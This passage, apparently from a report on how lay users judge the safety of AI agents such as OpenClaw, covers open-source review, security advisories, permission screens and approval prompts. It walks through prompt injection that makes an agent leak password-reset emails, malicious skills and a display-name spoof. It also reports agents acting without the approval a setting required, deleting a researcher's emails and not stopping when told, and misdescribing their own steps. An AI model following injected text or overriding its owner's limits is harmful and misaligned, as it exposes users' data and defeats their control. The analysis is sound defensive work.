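Removing the cloned skills from the store did not uninstall them from people's computers, according to TechRadar's article about them. A skill may also have written instructions into the agent's memory, and these can keep influencing the agent after the user deletes the skill. When AIR published its November report, 487 public repositories still carried copies of the malicious files, although the attacker's original account was gone.

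Stores review skills mainly to catch dishonest publishers, and this does little to prevent prompt injection or an agent's own mistakes. A clean listing is therefore a better reason to install a skill that formats recipes than one that reads messages from strangers and can send money.

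## Open source and the belief that many eyes have checked it

OpenClaw is open source, so anyone can read its code, copy it and suggest changes. Someone who doubts that a marketplace checks much may see this as a better guarantee, since thousands of strangers are free to search the code for anything harmful. Programmers have made this argument for decades, but it was originally about something narrower than safety.

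### What Raymond claimed

In *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system. Raymond was trying to explain why Linux worked so well even though Torvalds sometimes released more than one version a day. Most developers, Raymond included, had believed that a few dedicated people should spend months removing bugs before anyone else saw the program. Torvalds instead gave each version to a crowd of users, who ran into problems and could often read the code to see why. With enough of them, Raymond argued, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone".

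The eyeballs in this argument are testers and fellow developers, who cared enough about the software to learn how it worked and try to fix it. Torvalds added that one person usually finds a problem and another understands it, and that finding it is harder. He also marked some versions as stable so that cautious users could avoid the newest ones. Raymond was therefore claiming that a crowd fixes bugs quickly after a release, which could be true even if every new release were full of bugs.

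The popular version of the "many eyes" claim is that if anyone can check the code, somebody has. This drops the condition that many people actually look, and it extends the claim from ordinary bugs to security flaws. People notice an ordinary bug because something stops working, but a security flaw can go unnoticed for years until an attacker uses it. Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan compared the two in Google's Chromium browser, using 374,686 bugs and 703 security flaws. According to the summary in the Rochester Institute of Technology's list of papers, *Publications*, the link between them was weak, and the files with the most bugs for their size were not the ones with the most security flaws. A crowd that is good at finding ordinary bugs may therefore be much worse at finding security flaws.

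### What the inference needs

To get from "the code is public" to "my copy is safe", four things have to be true:

- somebody reads the part of the code that matters;
- that person is able to recognise the problem;
- they report it, and the maker fixes it;
- the copy on the user's computer matches the code they read, including the fix.

*Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a programming textbook, cautions readers to ask how many people will really look at their code, and how many of them are experienced and clever enough to find the bugs.

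Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 1,000 opens the code, one in 20 of those reads the part with the flaw, one in five of those would recognise it, and half of those would report it. Each user then has a one in 200,000 chance of producing a report. By the formula used earlier for complaints from users, an agent with a million users would almost certainly get at least one report. With 100,000 users the chance is about 39%, and for a skill with 1,000 users it is about 0.5%. These estimates are too high, because the formula assumes that readers miss things independently, whereas most people tend to miss a subtle flaw in the same way.

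The fourth condition, that the code people check is the code users install, is easy to overlook. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses "backport gaps", where a project has fixed a flaw in its main public code but not in a version that people install. Someone who read the main code would correctly conclude that the flaw was fixed there, but users of the other version would still have it. An attacker could also read the fix and learn where the unrepaired copies were weak. The false OpenClaw installer that Huntress found is a cruder example, since its page displayed genuine code unrelated to the download.

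Programs also contain a lot of code that their makers did not write. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, looked at the ten latest updates of each of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in four public software libraries. A second person had reviewed every change in all of those updates for only 9% of the packages. About a fifth of the updates included at least one file that the researchers could not trace to the package's public source, though many of these files had innocent explanations, such as being generated by a program. Because these packages are so popular, they probably get more attention than most.

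Openness still has value. *Increased security through open source* (2008) points out that users can hire someone they choose to examine open code, and that developers take more care when they know others will see their work. It also cites evidence that open-source projects released patches almost twice as fast as makers of closed software. Lay users benefit from this without reading the code themselves, provided someone else reads it.

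### Whether more people make code safer

Meneely and Williams tested Linus's Law on security flaws by counting how many developers had changed each file in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), the programming language PHP, and Wireshark, a tool for examining network traffic. *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (Meneely, 2011) gives the fullest account. For each project, Meneely examined the changes made in the 16 to 24 months before a release and checked which files were later found to have a security flaw.

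In all three projects, the flawed files had been changed by more developers than the other files, the opposite of what we would expect if more developers made a file safer. In Linux, 44.4% of the files that nine or more developers had changed contained a known flaw, compared with 2.9% of the rest. In the replication that RIT lists, files changed by six or more developers were at least four times as likely to have a flaw as other files in each of the projects.

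This is weaker evidence against the "many eyes" idea than it sounds. Meneely counted only people who changed a file, not those who just read it. The flawed Linux files had also been changed more often, 14.2 times on average compared with 4.0 for the others, and each change could introduce a mistake. Important files probably attract both more developers and more people searching for flaws, so more of their flaws become known. Linux files with nine or more developers made up only 9.5% of the flawed files, so having many developers can't explain most of them.

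A later study of Chromium bears more directly on this belief because it counted reviewers. Meneely and colleagues analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 flaws that the reviews had missed. Files that more developers had reviewed were again more likely to be flawed, even after the researchers allowed for file size. But files were less likely to be flawed if their reviewers had previously worked on fixing security flaws, according to RIT's summary. Developers may well ask for more reviewers when a change looks risky, which would explain the first result. The second suggests that a few reviewers with security experience are more useful than a large number without it, and a project's front page doesn't show whether such reviewers have checked the code.

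### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, open-source software that encrypts connections to a large share of the world's websites. A missing check on the length of a message let anyone on the internet read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time, which could include passwords and encryption keys. A second developer had reviewed the change before it went in and missed the error. The flawed code was public for about two years before researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the problem in 2014. Millions of people depended on OpenSSL, but the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and hardly anyone worked on it full-time.

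Heartbleed was an honest mistake, but the 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, was deliberate. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful contributions, became one of the maintainers, and then added code that would have given an attacker control of many Linux servers. Jia Tan disguised part of the code as test files and included the script that activated it in the packaged release but not in the public repository, so a volunteer reading the repository would not have seen the script.

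Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in xz by accident about five weeks after the first affected release. While measuring the speed of something else, Freund noticed that logging in to a computer took about half a second longer than it should, and traced the delay to xz. By then the bad versions had reached test editions of several Linux systems, but few editions that ordinary people used.

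Both sides of the argument cite this case as evidence. Freund could trace the problem partly because the code was open, and he could warn everyone at once. But the discovery depended on an unusually curious engineer and a backdoor that happened to be slow. The attacker had also earned trust by behaving well in public for years, and an equally patient attacker would get past most of the cues a lay user has for judging a publisher.

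### Whether lay users believe it

It isn't clear that many lay users hold this belief. None of the studies of lay users' cues described earlier recorded public source code as a reason for choosing a tool. For *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools*, Abu-Salma and colleagues (2017) interviewed 60 people about messaging apps and found that the vast majority did not understand end-to-end encryption, the main protection that several of those apps advertised. If people don't understand the main protection an app advertises, it seems unlikely that many of them consider its source code.

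Someone who knows little about software could just as easily conclude that publishing code makes it less safe, because attackers can read it too. Public code does help attackers, who need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to find all of them. But keeping code secret gives limited protection, because attackers can test a closed program from outside or take it apart. Secrecy also keeps out most of the people who would have reported a problem.

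Lay users probably get the belief from others. A technically minded friend or an article might mention that OpenClaw is open source, as if that made it safe, and the user takes it to mean that experts have approved it. If so, the belief would matter mostly because it influences technical users, whose advice others follow. An experiment could test this by showing people the same agent with and without the words "open source" and asking what they think the words mean.

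### What AI found in old code

In 2026, AI systems began to read public code on a larger scale than human reviewers ever had. Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, many of them ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering.

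SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* describes another flaw, which had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years. Anthropic, quoted in PC Gamer, writes that the flaw was "missed by every fuzzer and human who has reviewed the code". A fuzzer is a program that feeds software strange input to try to break it. FFmpeg and OpenBSD are especially good tests of the folk belief because capable people had been reading their code for decades. In October, Sabin's *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had found a serious flaw in PHP, one of the projects Meneely had studied 15 years earlier.

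These results also suggest a remedy, which is to have language models read the code. A thousand runs of Anthropic's system over OpenBSD turned up several dozen other findings and cost less than $20,000, far less than paying specialists to read the same code a thousand times. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on one academic test, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The service it announces gives open-source projects free, regular scans. Such scans could come close to meeting the first two conditions, at least for projects that ask for them.

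The third condition has become the bottleneck. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had checked only about 6,000 by hand. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings by 9 November, of which Anthropic's public record listed 217 as fixed. Since September, the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells information about security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The record may also lag behind repairs that projects have made without telling Anthropic, so the true number of fixes could be much higher, though even ten times as many would leave most of the findings unfixed.

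Some of the findings are also wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws, although Anthropic says that 94.2% of its findings overall are correct. Volunteers who have to sort through such reports have less time to fix the serious flaws.

Attackers can also use AI models to find flaws. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin, an add-on for websites, in six hours. More than 40,000 sites used the plugin. Otto reported the flaw, but an attacker could have found it the same way and exploited it. Non-experts' worry that public code helps attackers is therefore more reasonable than it was a few years ago, particularly for small projects with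 thousands of users and no paid maintainers, which include many agent add-ons.

### How to read 470 security advisories

OpenClaw has had plenty of scrutiny. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examines 470 advisories, or notices of security flaws, filed against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026, and sorts them by the part of the system at fault.

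| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway, which connects all the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Links to messaging services such as Telegram | 119 | 25.3% |
| The filter that decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| The tools the agent uses | 69 | 14.7% |
| The container meant to confine the agent | 39 | 8.3% |
| Installation of plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| The text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
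| Other parts | 6 | 1.3% |

One of the flaws involved Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, where an owner could tell OpenClaw to accept messages only from "alice". OpenClaw checked for that name in both the sender's permanent identifier and their display name, which anyone could change. A stranger who changed their display name to "alice" could therefore give the agent orders. The developers had written an automatic test for this feature, but it passed because it checked only whether matching by name worked, not whether it was a good idea.

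On an optimistic reading, the 470 advisories show that scrutiny worked. Outsiders found and reported the flaws, and the developers fixed the ones that Suwansathit and colleagues describe in detail. They fixed the "alice" flaw mostly by deleting code, and they also wrote a tool to correct the settings of owners with a similar problem on Telegram. The same flaws might have remained in a closed product for years.

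The pessimistic reading is that good software doesn't have this many flaws to find. The same mistake of treating a name as proof of identity led to 13 advisories across different messaging services, because developers had built each connection separately, with no shared way to check who a sender was. Suwansathit and colleagues blame this pattern, in which each part makes its own decisions about trust, for many of the other flaws too. They show how an attacker could have combined three of the flaws to turn the model's output into full control of the computer. Fixing flaws one at a time doesn't remove the pattern that produces them.

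Both readings are probably right. Repeated mistakes of this kind are evidence of a hasty design, but readers can learn little from the total alone, partly because 13 advisories may describe one underlying error. The total also depends on who is counting. *ASTELD* (2026) cites public trackers that listed "100+" advisories for OpenClaw's first months of fame.

The pace of new reports is a little more informative. People filed about 4 advisories a day up to 16 February, 12 or 13 a day for the rest of that month, and 5 a day from March to mid-April. The drop after February is consistent with the easy flaws running out, but the rate also depends on how many people are looking and how much new code there is. With five advisories still being filed a day, flaws were not close to running out.

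A fix also doesn't help until it is installed on the user's computer. *ASTELD* cites reports of more than 15,000 copies of OpenClaw that attackers could take over from the internet through known flaws. Public scrutiny may have put the owners of those copies at greater risk, since attackers could learn from it how to get in.

### What nobody can read in the code

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concerned the text the model reads, which is where prompt injection happens. This doesn't mean the risk is small, because an advisory requires a specific fault in the program, and an agent that follows instructions in a malicious email may be running exactly as its developers wrote it. Reviewers can check that the code passes the email to the model, but they can't tell from the code what the model will do with it.

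In one of the 11, an OpenClaw agent session could send a message to another session, and the receiving model could not tell it from an instruction typed by the owner. As a fix, the developers had the software add a short label marking the message as coming from another session. Anyone can read the code and confirm that the label is there, but they have to test a model to find out whether the label changes how it responds.

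"Open source" on an agent's page describes the code that carries out decisions, not the model that makes them, which is a separate product. OpenClaw, for example, can work with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others (Wang, Ba and colleagues, *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, 2026). In the earlier tests by Wang, Tu and colleagues, the rate of harmful actions varied widely with the model, although the public agent code stayed the same. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download, but a model consists of billions of numbers, which nobody can read as they would read a program.

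Skills seem better suited to public checking because their main part is ordinary prose. A lay user can open the file and understand most of the words, but the model still chooses which actions to take. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw also gave an installed skill's text the same authority as the owner's instructions, and did not check that the text matched the version its author had published.

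Nearly all skills have files that anyone can read, so being able to read them barely changes the odds that a skill is safe. The 341 malicious skills that Koi found on ClawHub came with instructions that anyone could open, just as the legitimate ones did. A published review of the version on offer by a named person or organisation is better evidence, because it means someone has read the files.

Before installing a skill, a lay user can now also ask an AI assistant to read it and list everything it tells the agent to download, send or change. This is probably the most useful thing openness offers someone who can't read code. It works best when all the skill's instructions are in the package, because instructions on an outside page can change later, as they did in AIR's experiment.

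## The permission request at installation

Setting up an agent usually involves a permission request for standing access to data or functions, such as a folder of files or an email account. Unlike a star count or a badge, the request concerns what the agent will be able to do. People can conclude either "it asked for permission, so it is under control" or "it asks for too much, so it is dangerous". Nobody seems to have measured how many lay users of agents hold either belief. The best evidence comes from phone users, who have been answering such requests for well over a decade.

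### What Android users made of the list

In 2011, Android phones displayed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and the user could accept all of them or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether this list worked as a warning. Of the 308 Android users they surveyed, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app, and about 71% said they had looked at reviews.

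People often overstate their caution in surveys, so the researchers also watched 25 people install a coupon app on their own phones, without revealing an interest in security. Of the 24 whose attention they could classify, four looked at the list of permissions. Ten knew about the list but did not look at it, and the other ten had never noticed it.

Few people understood the permissions. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only 8 of 302 (2.6%) got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, though 53% of answers included at least one correct option. People often thought a permission allowed more than it did. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let the app charge their credit card,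 nearly as many as the 30 who thought it let the app make calls.

The 25 people in the laboratory study also had to say whether an app they used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine were right, which is no better than guessing. The list showed what the app could do, but to work out what it could not do, they had to know which of Android's 134 permissions were missing. One participant reasoned that the app could combine its access to personal information, phone calls and the network to send a text. That was wrong on Android, where sending texts needed a separate permission, but considering what permissions allow in combination is a good way to think about an agent.

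In the survey, 56.7% said they had decided against an app because of its permissions, and about 24% gave the number of permissions as a reason. In the laboratory study, only five of the 25 participants could describe such a decision in detail. Two of those five understood permissions very poorly, and one could not explain any correctly. Others had stopped worrying, including a woman who gradually lost her concern about sharing her location because so many apps asked for it.

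The list also appeared only after the person had chosen an app. *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process* (Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh, 2013) tested a short "Privacy Facts" display that people saw while they were still choosing. In tests with 20 people in a laboratory and 366 online, the display helped people choose apps that requested fewer permissions. An agent marketplace could likewise list each agent's access next to its star count. The choice would be harder than with apps, however, because much of an agent's usefulness comes from its access.

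### Requests that break expectations

A person who reads and understands a permission may still not foresee how an app will use it. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which 36 people spent a week with phones that recorded every use of a permission. The phones logged 27 million uses, or more than 100,000 per person per day. Three quarters of these uses happened when the person had no sign that the app was running.

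Afterwards, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing at 423 of these moments and told them what the app had accessed. The apps already had permission in every case, but participants said they would have blocked 35% of the requests. They thought just over half of those were irrelevant to what the app was for. People would probably refuse fewer than 35% in practice, because a real refusal, unlike a hypothetical one, might disable a feature they wanted. Still, agreeing to a permission at installation didn't mean agreeing to every use of it.

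Asking every time would not have worked either, because requests involving the 12 most sensitive permissions came up 213 times an hour for the average participant.

Phone makers settled on asking for permission once, when the app first needs the data. iPhones already worked this way when Android adopted it for sensitive permissions in version 6.0, released in 2015. Android 10 let people share their location only while using the app, and Android 11 added one-time permission for location, microphone and camera.

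After apps had begun asking for permissions during use, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, followed 1,719 people in ten countries and territories for 30 days. Participants denied 16.7% of about 36,000 requests. They denied 26.9% of the requests that surprised them and 12.2% of those they had expected. They had agreed to let a research app monitor their phones, so they were probably less wary than most people. On Android 10, two thirds of their location grants applied only while the app was in use, which suggests that many people will choose narrower access if they can.

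People also denied fewer requests when the app explained them (7.1%, compared with 15.4% without an explanation). But the app's developer writes the explanation, and an earlier analysis of about 83,000 Android apps, cited by Cao, Xia and colleagues, found that a significant proportion of these explanations were incorrect. A dishonest developer can therefore use a false explanation to get a permission. In 23% of grants, people said they agreed because they trusted the developer, so some decisions depended more on a familiar name than on the request itself.

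These studies all concern ordinary apps, but they suggest that lay users will often skip an agent's permission list, and that those who read it will judge better by asking whether each permission fits the task than by counting permissions. Even a careful reader learns less from an agent's list than from an app's.

### What "read your email" covers

A weather app that requests a phone's location will probably use it to look up the local forecast, because its developer wrote code to do that. Wu, Yang and colleagues point out in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that permissions granted at installation depend on somebody knowing in advance what data the program will need. With an agent, often nobody knows, because the agent chooses its actions during the task.

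Suppose a parent lets an agent read their email to find messages from school. The permission also covers bank statements, medical letters and password-reset links, and it lets anyone who knows the parent's address send text to the model, including a prompt injection. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, explain that for an agent, data and instructions are "unavoidably intertwined". A permission list can't let the agent read a message without taking in the instructions inside it, because the agent does both when it opens the message.

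People often grant this access on a consent screen. When a user links a Gmail account to an agent, for example, Google lists the access the agent requests and asks the user to agree. If the user does, Google gives the agent a digital key for that access, so the agent never needs the password. Most of these screens use OAuth, a standard older than today's agents. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, treats how far OAuth can be adapted to agents as an open question. A consent screen can accurately describe access to one account, but it does not show what the agent could do by combining that account with everything else it has access to.

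### How separate permissions add up to a leak

Imagine that the parent gives the agent permission to read email, open web pages and send email. They ask it to find the date of a school trip and check the museum's opening hours. An attacker has planted text on a web page about the museum, telling any agent that reads it to find the newest password-reset email and forward it to a certain address. The leak then takes three steps:

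1. The agent opens the page, and the planted text enters the model's input.
2. If the model follows the instruction, the agent searches the mailbox and finds a reset link.
3. The agent emails the link to the attacker, who may then be able to take over the account.

The parent has permitted each kind of action. The leak requires text from an attacker, private data and a way to send that data out. The table shows which permissions provide each of these. The table applies when only the owner sees the agent's answers, web access doesn't include a browser already logged in to the mailbox, and the agent has no other access.

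| Permission | Attacker's text can get in | Private email within reach | Data can get out | Can email leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read email only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Open web pages only | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Send email only | No | No | Yes | No |
| Open web pages and send email | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Read and send email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read email and open web pages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
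| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by several routes |

No single permission allows the leak, but some pairs do, such as reading email and opening web pages. An attacker can put the instruction in an email, so the agent doesn't have to visit a web page to receive it. The agent can then send data out without permission to send email. It opens a web address with the stolen text added to the end, and whoever runs the site can read that text. A cautious parent might refuse "send email" because it sounds the most dangerous, but still let the agent leak data by opening web pages.

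An ordinary app can combine permissions too. One with access to a person's contacts and the internet could upload the contacts. But its developer has to write the code for that, and a reviewer might find it. With an agent, anyone whose text it reads can suggest a new combination at any time. A list of ten permissions contains 45 possible pairs, and few users will check them all.

### Whether the settings hold

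A permission limits an agent only if some part of the system enforces it. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They connected test email accounts or folders where they could, tried each permission setting, and then withdrew access to check whether it ended.

Claude offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking. A record of the action in the browser listed it as needing no approval, and Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's request. A draft does little harm, and a user who asks for one probably wants it, but the setting did not reliably require approval. Only blocking the tool entirely was sure to prevent this. Michael and Roesner reproduced the result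 at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic.

Researchers found no way within Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer, to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without the access, but old sessions still had it when the user reopened them. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser. The agent could open Gmail in the browser without the permission that ChatGPT needed to open it in a normal chat.

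Two researchers ran these tests on products from two companies, and the products may have changed since. The tests show that a lay user can choose a cautious option and not get what it describes, but they don't show how often a setting fails in everyday use. Michael and Roesner also cite a survey of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang, which found a similar mismatch between the permissions people selected and the broader ones that took effect.

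Researchers have proposed many alternatives. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, or that infer what each user would want. Twelve reduced the work for the user, for example by accepting rules in plain language. Eleven expressed the rules formally and precisely, and twelve enforced them without relying on a language model to decide what was allowed. None did all three. These aims are hard to combine because lay users can't write formal rules, and a language model may make mistakes when it translates a plain-language rule such as "don't share my passport number" into a formal one. Only six of the systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

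Letting users write their own rules may not help much either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?*, the rules people wrote in advance blocked fewer unwanted actions than approving actions one by one or leaving the review to a model.

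### Predicting what a person would allow

Software could also learn a person's choices and answer most permission requests for them. Wu and colleagues tested this with 205 people in the United States, who decided what data an imagined assistant could share with its tools. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task did not need, and participants were warned that this might happen.

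Participants still shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was needed, and about 38% of the time even when they recognised that it wasn't. Nobody made the right choice on every item. People were more careful with obviously sensitive data, and in 46.3% of cases they withheld a social security number that the task needed. The data in the study was imaginary, so people may be more careful with their own.

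The researchers then built a program to predict these decisions. It gave a language model each person's earlier answers, some facts about the person, and predictions based on people who had answered similarly. It was right 85.1% of the time. It allowed 15.2% of the requests that people had refused and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. When the program acted only on its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered only 25.9% of requests, and the user had to decide the rest.

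The 85.1% is less impressive than it sounds. People had allowed 69.3% of the requests in the test, so a program that always said yes would have been right that often. The researchers' program did worse than that (66.9%) when it had no record of a person's earlier choices. The test also left out every answer in which someone wanted the assistant to ask again next time. These made up more than half of all answers and probably included the hardest decisions.

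Wu and colleagues present the program as a first exploration. It could spare people many routine questions, but it predicts what a person would allow, which may not be safe. People shared a lot of data that the task did not need, so a program that predicted their choices perfectly would allow the same sharing.

### What a request does show

A permission request can show the most an agent can do, if something outside the language model enforces that limit. Suppose Google gives an agent a key that can only read a calendar. That key can't delete an appointment, even if the publisher is dishonest, someone plants an instruction for the agent, or the agent misunderstands its owner. Most of the other cues are at best evidence about the publisher, but an enforced limit reduces the harm that all three problems can cause.

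An agent may have more access than the permission screen shows, because it may have another route to the same data, as ChatGPT's agent mode did. On OpenClaw, permission to run any command covers much of what a more detailed list would mention separately, since a command can read, change or delete files. People who wait for a warning before worrying about a new skill may never see one if the skill contains only written instructions, because the agent can carry those out with the access it already has.

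People who assume an agent is under control because it asked for permission are confusing a limit on what it can do with supervision of what it does. An agent that deletes a person's old emails when asked to organise them may have had permission to delete emails. An installation screen can record what an agent is allowed to do, but not what the user intends. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems distinguish between the two.

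The number of permissions an agent requests is a poor measure of how much damage it can do, although people are partly right to see an agent that asks for too much as dangerous. An agent that controls the lights, music and thermostat may need ten permissions and be able to do little damage, while one that can only read and send email can leak a whole mailbox. Wide access is also weak evidence that the publisher is dishonest, because agents from honest publishers need it too. A request unrelated to the agent's job is a better reason for suspicion.

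A permission list mainly helps a user estimate how much harm an agent could do, which is H in the earlier formula. Refusing a permission can sometimes reduce that harm enough to make the agent worth installing, provided the agent still works without the permission and can't get the same data another way.

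## The belief that the agent will ask first

People who have given an agent wide access may still feel safe because they expect it to ask before doing anything serious. Many agents do make approval requests, asking mid-task about a particular action such as deleting a file or paying a bill. In the discussions about household energy agents mentioned earlier, every participant at first preferred an agent that acted only with explicit permission.

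For a question to prevent harm, the software has to stop and ask, the question has to describe the action accurately, the owner has to refuse, and the refusal has to hold. If each chance below assumes that the earlier steps went well, then:

**chance of preventing the harm = chance of a question × chance it is accurate × chance the owner refuses × chance the refusal holds**

In a hypothetical case where all four chances are 90%, asking first prevents about 66% of harmful actions. If the owner refuses only 14% of harmful requests and the other three chances stay at 90%, it prevents about 10%.

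### When the agent asks

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products, many of them for programmers, and found that 15 had approval requests as of April 2026. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tried nine agents and found that they rarely asked for confirmation. Some paused only when they lacked something they needed to continue, such as a password or payment details. A user could easily mistake such a pause for a safety check, but the agent might have carried on if it had already had the card number.

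Telling an agent to ask first doesn't guarantee that it will, either. Wang, Li and Tian say relying on plain-language rules like this is "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting" (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to.

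When the software does force the agent to ask first, owners can often turn the questions off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, had at some point switched off the questions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the questions off.

In August 2026, Anthropic began letting a program decide by default which of Claude Code's actions could go ahead. In October, it announced the same default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Someone who installs one of these apps expecting to be asked before each serious action is therefore relying on a default that Anthropic has largely replaced.

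### Whether the question describes the action

In a preliminary study, Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use agents, and the most common error was a mismatch between the agent's description of a step and what it had done. One description read "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. These descriptions were records of past steps, not approval requests, but an agent that misdescribes what it has done could also misdescribe what it is about to do. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had approved an action, and the agent then did something different from what the programmer expected.

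A request can also be accurate but uninformative. If an agent writes a short program and asks to run it, the owner may see only the program's name. They would have to read the code to know what they were approving, and few lay users could do that.

The agent's own explanation may make things worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated checker that never receives the agent's comments on its own actions. The engineers removed them because the agent might generate a persuasive excuse, such as claiming that the user had already approved the action. A person following the conversation still reads those comments and could be persuaded by them.

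### How attention fades

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they meet repeatedly. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured it in two experiments. The first recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they looked at security warnings over a five-day working week. Their attention fell with repetition and only partly recovered by the next day.

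The second experiment took place on people's own phones. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students visited an Android app store, installed three apps and ranked them. The researchers had secretly built the store. They told the students not to install any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on this rule before starting, and they could lose course credit for breaking it too often.

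At first, the students rejected 87% of the apps that broke the rule, but after three weeks they rejected only 64%. The rate fell most, to 55%, among students whose warnings always looked the same. It was 76% among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

The students' attention declined even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. In the study's statistical model, each extra warning of the unchanging kind cut the odds of a rejection by about 2.7%. Over 70 warnings, that takes the odds from about 8 to 1 down to about 1.2 to 1. The students still cared about the danger at the end, when they rated their concern about the four forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7.

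This study was about ordinary apps, and its participants were students who had to install something every day. More than a third of the warnings they saw involved a forbidden permission. Dangerous requests from an agent are probably much rarer, so its owner has even less reason to keep checking them closely.

### Browser warnings that worked

People do heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed in May and June 2013. People continued past only 9% to 23% of the malware and phishing warnings, depending on the browser and the type of warning. A third kind, the SSL warning, appears when the browser can't confirm a website's identity. People continued past 33.0% of these in Firefox but 70.2% in Chrome.

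Wang, Li and Tian claim that people click through more than 90% of SSL warnings, but the study they cite was about security analysts' views of alarms. The browser records are much better evidence, and they show that people's behaviour depends heavily on the warning's design. Firefox required three clicks to continue and by default remembered the user's decision about a site, while Chrome required one click and showed the warning again every time. Google later redesigned Chrome's warning, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

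The malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, and a person who heeded one lost only a web page. By contrast, an agent mostly asks about harmless actions, and refusing usually interrupts work the person wanted done. Akhawe and Felt also found signs that technically skilled people ignored warnings more often than other people did. Lay users may therefore be more careful with agents than the programmers in most of the studies below.

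### What a 93% approval rate shows

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval requests. That rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because a careful user would also accept most requests if most were harmless. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. One user refuses all 10, along with 60 harmless requests because they want the work done differently. Another approves all 10 and refuses 70 harmless ones. Both users have approved 930 requests, or 93%.

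By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The company also reported that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work. This suggests that people do object when they are given something worth reading, though plans may also be wrong more often than single actions.

Programmers give mixed accounts of how carefully they read permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

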